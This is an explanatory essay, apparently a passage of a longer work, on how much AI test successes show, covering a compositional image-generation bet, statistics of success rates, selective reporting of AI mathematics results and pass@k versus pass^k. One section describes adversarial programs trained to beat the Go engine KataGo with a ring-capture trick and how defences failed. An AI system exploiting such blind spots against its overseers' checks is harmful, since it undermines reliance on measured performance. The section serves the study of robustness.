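A model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, trained a model further and saw its score on a reasoning benchmark fall by almost half. The model often gave the right answer but kept writing, because their training had left out the signal that teaches a model to stop. When they restored the signal, the score rose from 25 to 66, higher than before the extra training.

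### The bet on five pictures

The best-documented dispute about such inferences concerns DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. In 2022, it was bad at compositionality, or putting the parts of a description together correctly. When asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid beside it, it drew most of the pieces but mixed up their colours and positions. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix this. A commenter called Vitor replied that the task required "an actual internal world model" and that truly solving it seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI.

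They bet $100 on it. Alexander, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, sets out the terms. On June 1, 2025, the best available image model would get five prompts:

- a library scene in stained glass, in which a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven holds a key in its mouth
- an oil painting, set in a factory, of a man who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- a digital picture of a child riding through a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
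- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The model would draw ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images had the scene "correct in every particular".

These terms were lenient. If the model drew each scene correctly only one time in ten, with every image independent of the others, it would have a 65% chance of producing at least one good image for a given prompt and about a 77% chance of doing well enough to win the bet.

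Alexander announced in September 2022 that he had already won. He judged that Google's Imagen had succeeded on the cat, llama and basketball prompts, with robots substituted for people because Imagen would not generate people. PARTI, another Google model, succeeded on two prompts and got a third right on the eleventh image, which was one over the limit.

Surge AI, which employs people to rate AI output, showed the Imagen pictures to ten of its raters. Only the picture of the cat clearly passed. The raters split evenly on whether the object at the llama's rear was a bell on its tail, and none thought the robot looked like a farmer. Alexander then withdrew his claim and waited.

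Marcus had objected that the test gave the model ten tries at each item and had only five items, when a proper benchmark, Winoground, had 1,600. Alexander had also tried several models and celebrated the best. Marcus compared the result to tossing a few coins and getting mostly heads. That comparison is unfair, because a coin lands heads half the time, while a model without the relevant ability would practically never paint a cat in a top hat by accident. The better objection is that success on five scenes is little evidence of success on others. Alexander had written that he wasn't claiming Imagen had fully mastered compositionality, only that the pictures were "some evidence" that ordinary progress would be enough.

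Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), gives the later scores:

| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Graded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI's raters |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI's team |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with the agreed judge |

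GPT-4o got all five right on the first try, so the generous allowance of ten tries didn't matter. The judge, a writer known as Gwern, accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Alexander later thought the graders had been right to reject the earlier models, which had got some scenes right by coincidence.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but denied that GPT-4o had mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, and a company could have trained its model on pictures made to match them. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, among them a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. It failed four times in a row. He concluded that the model did well on prompts people had already discussed and worse on others.

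His evidence doesn't quite show that, because the stage scene was both new and much harder than a farmer with a basketball, and either difference could explain the failures. Marcus himself reports that GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist holds a blue frisbee and a red basketball sits on top of it. That scene was new and about as hard as the five in the bet, so the model's success counts against the idea that it had only memorised those five. Alexander admitted that GPT-4o failed when he asked for a fox wearing lipstick and holding a basketball and a newspaper, with a raven on its shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. GPT-4o could probably combine a few parts in new ways but failed when there were too many.

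The result was a bigger problem for Vitor, who had said that such pictures required a world model. After June 2025, anyone who agreed with him had to accept either that GPT-4o had a world model or that the pictures had never required one, and the bet couldn't show which was true.

In 2022, Marcus used a horse riding an astronaut as a test case because image models kept putting the astronaut on top. Willison (2026) posted a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. This single picture refutes the claim that no image model can draw a horse riding an astronaut.

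### Go programs and the ring of stones

Five pictures are a small sample, but the board game Go suggests that even an enormous number of successes would not make the inference safe. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, is far better than people at ordinary play. A natural inference is that KataGo must be able to tell when a group is in danger, because nobody could beat champions without that ability.

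Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, though it loses to human amateurs. Its main trick is to get KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, then surround it. KataGo doesn't respond to the threat until it is too late. More search helped KataGo only a little. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo made 10 million steps of search before each move. Human experts learned the trick and used it without a computer's help, and it also worked against other top programs.

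The premise was false, since a program can beat every champion without being able to judge ring-shaped groups, presumably because they seldom decide a normal game. KataGo really was strong against ordinary opponents, but that strength did not show that it understood these groups as any decent amateur does.

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original adversary, which refuted any claim that it couldn't beat that opponent. But when the researchers trained the adversary a little further, using 8% of the computing power that the defence had taken, its win rate went from 0% back up to 92% with only a slight variant of the old trick. The developer added more positions, but the May 2024 version still lost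 56% of games to another variant of the trick, even with a large amount of search.

For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues put a copy of KataGo through nine rounds in which it learned to beat an adversary and the adversary then learned to beat it. The final version beat all the earlier adversaries but lost 42% of games to the last one. A new adversary won 81% of games when the program searched little but only 4% when it searched eight times as much, so the training offered some protection. The third defence replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a vision transformer. That program lost 78% of games to an adversary adapted to it.

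Human players see little difference between these rings, and a novice can learn to defend against all of them from one explanation. The programs had to learn nearly every version separately. Tseng and colleagues found that any fixed attack is easy to stop, so a program's success against a known attack is little evidence that it will stop the next one.

AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that KataGo has since moved to transformer networks, which make it stronger. The earlier transformer program had the same weakness, so it would be rash to assume the change has fixed it.

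In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one. Experts using the ring trick had beaten KataGo years before, although PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* described Shin as the first human to defeat it. Shin used a different method, winning the deciding game by quietly holding territory, with little fighting. He had a two-stone head start and five hours to think, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. His victory therefore does not refute the claim that no human can beat KataGo on even terms in ordinary play.

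### The complaint about moving goalposts

If critics can always answer that a success came by some other route, we can fairly ask whether anything could change their minds. Alexander made this complaint in *My Bet*. In his account, somebody releases an impressive AI, and a critic, usually Marcus, finds simple tasks it fails and says they require true intelligence. A bigger model of the same sort then does those tasks, and the critic finds slightly harder ones.

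GPT-3 correctly answered between five and seven of nine questions that Marcus had used to show GPT-2's weaknesses, depending on how strict the grading was. For each, Alexander also tried a similar question of his own, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's examples. A newer version of GPT-3 scored four and a half out of six, by his grading, on questions that the original had failed. He concluded that Marcus might still be right that these models are missing an ingredient, but that none of the examples had been evidence of it.

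Marcus replied that his standard hadn't changed since a book he published with Ernest Davis in 2019. He said the issue was whether models still failed at physical, social and practical reasoning in general, and the particular sentences were only illustrations. Davis pointed out that Alexander had re-tested only questions the old model got wrong, so he could detect improvement but not decline. If a model has a 50% chance of getting any question right, it will miss about 50 out of 100, then get about 25 of those right on a second try, even though the model hasn't changed. Marcus still accepted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2.

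Both men have a point, but Marcus's version of the claim is too easy to defend. In 2022 he offered to bet that he and Davis would find lots of failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. A day of searching will find mistakes in almost any imperfect system, including a person. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. Few people would say that the child had no understanding of the world. A critic who counts the failures a search finds, but not how often the system fails, never has to admit that models have improved, because better models may only make the search longer.

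### Agreeing on the test beforehand

The picture bet avoided much of this because its terms fixed the prompts, number of tries, pass mark, date and judge. Marcus could therefore dislike the bet and still agree that Alexander had won it.

The bet's terms were weaker on grading. "Correct in every particular" sounds strict, but Alexander and the raters scored the same Imagen pictures differently. Later, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Imagen 3 four out of five, while Alexander gave it three. Forecasters had trouble too. The community on the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance at 90% in *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), and the answer was no.

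Publishing the prompts three years ahead was also a mistake, since it made memorisation possible. It is better to publish a description of the class of tasks and write the tasks after the model comes out. A tester can also search for difficult variants, as the researchers did with Go. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences* (2026) describes how to do this for models that learn a board game from records of play. At each turn, an opponent chooses the legal move most likely to make the model reply with an illegal one. A model that has learned the rules should reply legally to any legal move, however unusual.

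In 2025 Marcus offered Alexander a new bet, that counterexamples to compositionality would still be "easy to find" at the end of 2027. With that wording, the two could argue for years about what counts as easy. They might instead agree that someone with no stake in the result will write 100 scenes after the chosen model's release, each with five characters who have one odd feature apiece. The model would get one try at each scene, and Marcus would win if it got fewer than half right. Before the test, Marcus would also say whether 95 correct scenes would convince him that the model had the general ability, and Alexander would say what he would conclude from 20.

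## What one success says about a success rate

Two people can agree on a test beforehand and still conclude too much from it if the test is short. The accounting firm's agent has prepared one return correctly in one attempt, an observed success rate of 100%. Nobody at the firm would believe this figure, and simple arithmetic shows that many lower rates also fit the result.

The arithmetic assumes that every attempt has the same probability of success, p, and that no attempt affects another. Both assumptions make a few attempts look more informative than they are.

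### One attempt

Researchers usually report their uncertainty about a rate as a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method whose intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time over many experiments. The exact method excludes any value of p that would make the observed result too unlikely. The lower end is the p at which an agent would do at least this well only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the p at which it would do at most this well only 2.5% of the time.

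An agent with success rate p has probability p of doing at least as well as one success in one attempt, so the lower end of the interval is 2.5%. The upper end is 100%, because no agent can do better than one out of one. The interval therefore includes even an agent that gets 39 returns out of 40 wrong.

People who want a single number sometimes use the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century. After s successes in n attempts, it gives the chance that the next attempt succeeds as

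(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After one success in one attempt, the rule of succession puts the chance of another success at two thirds. But this is correct only for someone who, before the first attempt, considered every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. This assumption, called a flat prior, implies a 50% chance of success on the first attempt, even at a task that no agent may ever have done. Suppose a more sceptical accountant starts with a prior equivalent to having seen 1 success and 99 failures. After the same correct tax return, the accountant should put the chance of another at 2 in 101, or about 2%. Both calculations are correct, and nearly all of the difference between 67% and 2% comes from what the two people believed beforehand.

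### Successes in a row

Now suppose the agent gets ten different returns right out of ten. If its failure rate is f, the chance of such a run is (1 − f)^10, which falls to 5% when f is about 26%. So at 95% confidence the firm can rule out only failure rates above 26%. (This limit puts the whole 5% on one side, since the firm cares only about how bad the agent might be. On the same basis, the lower limit after one success would be 5% instead of 2.5%.)

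For longer runs, a shortcut called the rule of three puts the highest failure rate f that fits n straight successes at about 3 ÷ n. This rate satisfies (1 − f)^n = 0.05, and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) ≈ −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so n × f is about 3.

| Successes in a row | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
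| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Showing that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time therefore takes about 299 successes in a row. A single failure raises that to 473 attempts. The iPhone app cost about $1,000, so 299 attempts at that price would cost about $300,000. Finding out how long a task an agent can do 99% of the time is expensive for the same reason.

The test is also hard to pass, even for a reliable agent. An agent whose true success rate is exactly 99% has only a 5% chance of getting through 299 attempts without a failure. One with a 99.9% success rate would pass only about three times in four.

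### The attempts that nobody publishes

All of this assumes that the firm reports every attempt. Suppose a vendor has an agent that gets 1% of returns right, and it keeps trying until one comes out correct. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − 0.99^k, so the vendor has a 50% chance of having a success to publish after 69 attempts and a 95% chance after 299. The number 299 appears again because anything that happens 1% of the time, whether a failure or a success, has a 95% chance of happening at least once in 299 attempts.

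One success can be strong evidence, at least for people who have already narrowed the possible success rates to two that are far apart. Suppose the partners think there is a 10% chance that the agent is good, meaning that it gets 90% of such returns right, and a 90% chance that it is bad and gets 1% right. They choose one return in advance, watch one attempt, and see it succeed. A good agent is 90 times as likely as a bad one to succeed, so the chance that the agent is good rises from 10% to 91%.

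If they had instead read an announcement from a vendor prepared to try up to 299 times, they should hardly have changed their minds. A good agent is practically certain to succeed at least once in that many tries, but a bad one will do so 95% of the time, so the chance that the agent is good rises only to about 10.5%. If the vendor would have kept trying until the agent succeeded, the announcement shows only that the success rate isn't zero.

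Nobody has to hide anything for this to happen. Imagine that 20 teams each try five models with three prompts, once per combination. That makes 300 attempts. If each has a 1% chance, it is about 95% likely that some team succeeds, and that team can honestly report a success after at most 15 tries of its own. When the chances differ, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

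The formula overstates the chance of at least one success when attempts share a weakness. If every model misreads the same clause of tax law, the three-hundredth attempt will probably fail for the same reason as the first.

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that AI companies and others announce their successes in mathematics but not their failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the human help and the computing power. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Even the companies could not supply the full denominator, because, as Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) points out, hobbyists can try these problems too.

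In August 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to ten problems on which mathematicians had made no progress on the main result for at least a decade. It said each solution cost under $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. OpenAI's Noam Brown, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, confirmed that it had failed on other major problems but didn't say how many. That number doesn't affect whether the ten proofs are correct, but it would help a mathematician decide whether to spend $2,000 on another problem.

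Fixing the problems in advance removes much of the difficulty, but a reader still needs to know whether a score belongs to one system or several. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) tested several AI systems on the same ten research problems, which had come up in mathematicians' own work. According to Tao, seven of the ten received a passing grade. This means that at least one of four systems passed each of those seven problems, and any single system may have passed fewer. Even if one system had passed all seven, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate would be 35% to 93%.

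### What a report has to state

The mathematicians in the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence asked colleagues how companies should publish AI-generated mathematics and received over 600 replies. The group's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks companies to name the model and publish the prompts, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also asks companies that release many results together to explain how they chose the problems and report how many problems of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve.

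To recover a success rate for any kind of task, a reader needs a little more than that:

- every task tried, how the testers chose it, and whether they chose it before they saw any results
- the number of attempts at each task and the rule for stopping
- what counted as one attempt, including its limits on time and money, and what happened to runs that crashed
- the models, scaffolds and prompts tried, including the ones that the testers gave up on
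- any help from people during the run
- who judged the successes and by what standard, and whether anyone also checked the answers that the agent itself rejected

Researchers differ on whether to count crashed runs as failures. *h1* (2026) describes a theorem-proving system that was run 16 times on one problem. All 16 runs ended because the proof-checking software timed out, and the paper counts every one as a failure. In extra attempts outside their main test, Adamczewski and Bloom left out runs that broke down for technical reasons. Either choice is defensible. A firm that wants to know whether a return will be ready by Friday should count the crashes, while someone studying the model's mathematical ability might not.

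OpenAI followed part of this advice in October 2026, when it released 722 papers by an internal model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the release includes statistics on how many problems the model attempted. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems and that the papers fell into 372 groups of results. But only ten of the proofs came with their prompts, as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math*.

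### Aletheia and the 700 open problems

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study from Google DeepMind, shows how much a full count of results can change an assessment of an AI system. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website listing the more than one thousand problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. From December 2 to 9, 2025, the researchers ran an agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that the site then marked as open. The agent checked its own answers and passed on those it classified as possibly correct, which mathematicians then graded.

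| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 | 100% |
| Answers that the agent passed on | 212 | 30.3% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9.0% |
| Correct and about the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new | 4 | 0.6% |

The count dropped from 63 to 13 because fifty answers were valid solutions to a question Erdős hadn't meant to ask, often a trivial one. Sometimes the website or Erdős himself had left something out, but mostly the agent had chosen the wrong meaning of an ambiguous term. A computer check of the proofs would not have caught this, because the proofs were valid.

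Of the 13 that remained, nine already had solutions in the literature. The agent had found five of these there and apparently worked out the other four itself. The remaining four solutions were new. The count of new solutions had once been nine, but it fell as the researchers and outside experts found earlier work, and fell again after the study became public. The researchers' own experts thought that none of the four new solutions merited its own research paper, though one, to problem 1051, was of mild wider interest. If Google had announced only that solution, readers would not have known about the other 699 attempts.

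The study thus supports several success rates, depending on the question. The graders could not settle whether 12 of the agent's 212 graded answers were technically correct, but 63 of the other 200 (31.5%) were. Of the open problems, 0.6% led to something new, with an exact 95% interval from 0.2% to 1.5%.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) objects that 13 out of 700 is not a rate of successful proof, since the 13 include solutions found in the literature and nobody had verified that all 700 problems were open. The human graders also didn't check the 488 answers that the agent held back, some of which may have been right. For problem 1051, the graders disagreed about whether the original answer was rigorous enough, so the published solution comes from a second run.

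One attempt by Aletheia also contains many smaller ones. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how one part of the agent writes a solution, a second looks for mistakes, and a third revises. This cycle repeats until the second part approves the solution or the agent reaches a preset limit. The 0.6% is therefore a rate for the whole agent, not for the model alone.

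### Later counts

Aletheia's results reflect the state of the art at the beginning of 2026. Around that time, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported on a public database of AI attempts at Erdős problems, in which 1% to 2% had succeeded. Researchers have since published counts for stronger systems.

| System | Problems tried | Solved | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
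| A proof-search agent, 2026 | 353 statements of Erdős problems | 9 | 2.5% | Adamczewski and Bloom |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 68 hard Erdős problems | 2 | 2.9% | Adamczewski and Bloom |
| Four other models, September 2026 | The same 68 | 0 each | 0% | Adamczewski and Bloom |
| OpenAI's internal model, October 2026 | About 4,000 open problems | 372, some only in part | About 9% | TechSpot |

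The problems differ too much for the last column to show a trend. Bloom chose the 68 for their interest and difficulty, and a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a leading journal. Many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved earlier were obscure ones that nobody had tried hard to solve. The standard of success differs too. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of its 372 problems, or about 6% of the 4,000.

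The same model's success rate can vary several-fold depending on the choice of problems. In September 2026, OpenAI published a chart in which this internal model solved, at best, nearly 48% of a selected set of open problems, according to Yicai's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026). A month later, its rate on the 4,000 problems was about a fifth of that. Differences in computing power may explain part of the gap, since the September figure was the model's best result, while the average October result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

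Adamczewski and Bloom gave each model one attempt per problem, with at most $300 and 72 hours. They then made extra attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with bigger budgets. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four. It solved three others in some attempts but not all, while 172 attempts at 56 further problems all failed. So the 2.9% is the chance of success on a problem drawn from the list, and may not be the chance on any particular problem. The extra attempts also brought the total cost to over $220,000, which can't be inferred from the $617 cost of the solution to problem 571.

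None of these zeros meant that AI could not solve the problems. By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in OpenAI's release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

### Error bars for small test sets

Epoch AI draws its scores on the 68 problems with error bars of one standard error on each side. For a success rate p measured on n tasks, the standard error is

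√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For GPT-6 Astra this gives 2.9%, plus or minus 2.0 percentage points. With hundreds of tasks and a score far from both 0% and 100%, about two thirds of such intervals contain the true rate, and about 95% do if the intervals are made twice as wide. This approximation fails with only two successes. The doubled interval would include impossible rates below zero, while the exact 95% interval runs from 0.4% to 10.2%.

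The formula does even worse for the four models that solved nothing. It gives them a standard error of zero, as if the test had proved that they could never solve such a problem. By the rule of three, their results are consistent with success rates of up to about 4.4%. For a small test, or a score near 0% or 100%, it is better to publish an exact interval along with the raw counts, so that readers can calculate other intervals.

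Solving two problems when another model solved none is also weak evidence of being the better model. If the two models were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the one that solved a problem only one of them solved, so the same model would solve both problems half the time. The repeated successes on problems 74 and 126 are better evidence that GPT-6 Astra had an ability the others lacked.

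### Tasks that resemble one another

More tasks help less when the tasks are alike. Suppose the accounting firm tests its agent on 300 returns and every one is correct. By the rule of three, the failure rate is at most 1%. But the 300 returns come from 30 clients, ten years for each, and an agent that understands how a client values its timber in one year will probably understand it in the next. For clusters of m tasks each, the effective number of independent tasks is roughly

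n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ measures how alike the results within a cluster are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.5, the 300 returns are worth about 55, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to more than 5%. If ρ is 1, they are worth 30, one per client.

The firm can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, so the cautious course is to count clients. When there are some failures, a simple remedy is to score each client and calculate the standard error from the spread of those scores. Repeated attempts at one task need the same treatment, because six solutions of problem 74 provide a lot of evidence about that problem but very little about the other 67. Clusters can also be less obvious. Seven of Bloom's problems concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum, and Adamczewski and Bloom admit that one new insight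 might conceivably settle all seven.

### Starting from a prior

A Bayesian analysis avoids the meaningless zero by combining the results with a prior. In the simplest version, the prior has the weight of a imaginary successes and b imaginary failures. After s real successes in n attempts, the estimated rate is

(a + s) ÷ (a + b + n)

Laplace's rule sets both a and b to 1. For a model that solved none of the 68 problems, it gives an estimate of 1.4%, with a 95% probability that the true rate is below 4.2%. The sceptical accountant's prior, with 1 success and 99 failures, gives 0.6%.

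For clustered tasks, a more elaborate version gives each client its own success rate and treats these rates as draws from a common distribution, estimated from all the returns together. A client with only two returns then gets an estimate close to the general average, while a client with fifty gets one based mostly on its own record. The firm can also predict the result for a client it has never served, but the prediction will be imprecise if the known clients' success rates differ a lot.

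The usual objection is that people can pick a prior to get the answer they want. A vendor could choose the flat prior and advertise a success rate of two thirds after one success. The best protection is to publish the prior before the test and to show the result under a second, more sceptical prior as well. The choice matters less as data accumulates, but a strong prior takes many trials to overcome. After 299 correct returns out of 299, the flat prior gives an estimate of 99.7% and the sceptical accountant's prior gives 75%. After 2,000 out of 2,000, the estimates are 99.95% and 95%.

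## Succeeding at least once and succeeding every time

A success rate is an average over tasks. If an agent gets half of the accounting firm's returns right, the rate doesn't show whether it fails on the same half every time. To find out, evaluators run each task several times and count the results in two ways, as Bjarnason and colleagues did with their software repairs. The two measures have confusingly similar names:

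- pass@k ("pass at k") is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds.
- pass^k ("pass hat k") is the probability that all k attempts succeed.

For a task at which the agent succeeds with probability p, and with independent attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

When k is 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal p, the chance of success on a single attempt. As k grows, pass@k rises towards 100% and pass^k falls towards zero. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent with a 70% chance of rebooking a flight correctly. Its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3) is about 97%, and its chance of succeeding all three times (pass^3) is 34.3%.

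### From writing code to serving customers

The older measure, pass@k, comes from code generation, and *PythonSaga* (2024) credits it to a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues. Programmers often have unit tests, which are small automatic checks of what a program does. They can ask a model for 100 versions of a program, run the tests on all of them and keep one that passes, so it doesn't matter if the other 99 fail.

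A customer who wants a refund can't pick the best of 100 conversations. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for this kind of work. In the benchmark, the agent is a customer service representative for an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). It has a written policy to follow and tools that read and change the company's database. A language model plays the customer. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and also exchange a pet bed and an office chair. If only one of these is possible, she wants whichever saves more money, and she asks how much each would save. The agent passes if the bottle's return is the only change to the database and the agent's messages contain both amounts. The customer's words differ from run to run, and the conversation can take any route to that result.

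GPT-4o, the best model tested, solved 61% of the shop tasks on an average try, but its pass^8 was just under 25%. Those scores are long out of date, but they show how much a model's reliability can vary from task to task. If GPT-4o's chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%. The real figure was more than ten times as high because GPT-4o could repeat its success on some tasks and hardly ever solved others.

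### Estimating the two measures from ten attempts

An evaluator never sees p, only c successes in n attempts. As long as n is at least k, there are estimates for both measures that are unbiased, meaning that they are right on average over many repetitions of the experiment:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n, and it is zero when k is larger than n. The pass@k formula, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), gives the share of all possible groups of k attempts, chosen from the n that the evaluator ran, that contain at least one success. The pass^k formula gives the share of those groups in which every attempt succeeded.

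Suppose the accounting firm's agent gets the furniture maker's return right in 8 of 10 attempts. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten attempts, and only one leaves out both failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1 ÷ 45, or 2.2%. The estimate of pass@8 is 100%, since every group of eight includes a success.

Putting the observed rate straight into p^k gives a flawed estimate of 0.8^8, or 16.8%. Statisticians call this a plug-in estimate. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain that it amounts to drawing eight attempts from the ten with replacement, so it can count the same success several times as if each were new.

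To see how large the error is, take an agent whose true success rate really is 80%, so that its true pass^8 is 16.8%. An evaluator who ran it ten times, and repeated the whole experiment many times over, would get these results:

| Successes in 10 | How often this happens | Unbiased estimate | Plug-in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 26.8% | 20% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 30.2% | 2.2% | 16.8% |
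| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0% | 5.8% or less |
| Average | | 16.8% | 28.7% |

The plug-in estimate is too high on average because a lucky run raises it more than an unlucky run lowers it. One more success than expected adds 26 percentage points, while one fewer subtracts only 11. For pass@k, the plug-in estimate is instead too low on average.

The table also shows why the unbiased estimate is unreliable for a single task: it jumps from 2% to 20% to 100% as the number of successes goes from eight to ten. Averaging it over many tasks makes it useful because the jumps cancel out. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* instead defines pass^k by the plug-in formula, so two papers could publish very different values of pass^8 for the same attempts.

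The results of repeated attempts at the same task are correlated, so more attempts are no substitute for more tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated an agent making 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, with true success rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for the average success rate, but the correct figure was 7.3.

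### Two agents that both average 50%

Evaluators have to calculate both measures for each task and then average the results, because two agents can each succeed in half of all attempts in different ways. An erratic agent might have an even chance on every task, while a selective agent might always solve half of the tasks and never solve the others.

| | Average success rate | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
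| Erratic agent | 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Selective agent | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Raising the average success rate to the tenth power gives 0.1% for both agents, which is right for the erratic agent but far too low for the selective one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) states the general rule that when success rates vary, pass^k is at least as high as the average rate raised to the power k.

Users can learn to avoid the selective agent's failures, as with the agent that failed only on companies with foreign subsidiaries, as long as the hopeless tasks share a feature that staff can recognise beforehand. They can't learn to avoid the erratic agent's failures. But trying again will nearly always fix those failures, provided there is a way to tell a correct return from a wrong one, whereas it will never fix the selective agent's.

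A high pass^k means that an agent's success on a task can be repeated on that same task. The selective agent's pass^10 of 50% is therefore not its chance of getting through ten different returns without a mistake. If the firm picks ten returns at random from a large pile, the chance that all ten are of the kind the agent can do is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%, which is also the erratic agent's chance of completing all ten.

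### Thinkingbox: 507 tasks, 20 attempts each

Two recent models come close to these imaginary agents. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested 18 models on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks. The tasks are set in a fictional online shop, hotel company and car insurer, and in the internal help desks of a fictional bank and consulting firm. For example, when a bank employee asks for access to an application, the agent has to check the employee's role, existing access and approvals before granting it. A language model plays the employee or customer and reveals some facts only if the agent asks.

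Each model made 20 attempts at each task, or 10,140 in all, and every attempt began with a fresh copy of the database. An attempt passes only if the database ends up in exactly the right state, with nothing missing and nothing extra. For 30 of the tasks the agent's closing message also has to meet a requirement, such as keeping a confidential detail confidential. These are the nine models that solved the most tasks on all 20 attempts:

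| Model | Average success rate | pass@20 | pass^20 as published | Tasks solved 20 times out of 20 | Tasks solved 0 times out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% | 231 | 147 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 30.6% | 128 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 88.6% | 25.4% | 102 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 86.8% | 22.0% | 82 | 67 |
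| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.1% | 56.2% | 15.5% | 70 | 222 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% | 68 | 31 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 84.8% | 11.8% | 44 | 77 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.3% | 10.9% | 38 | 54 |

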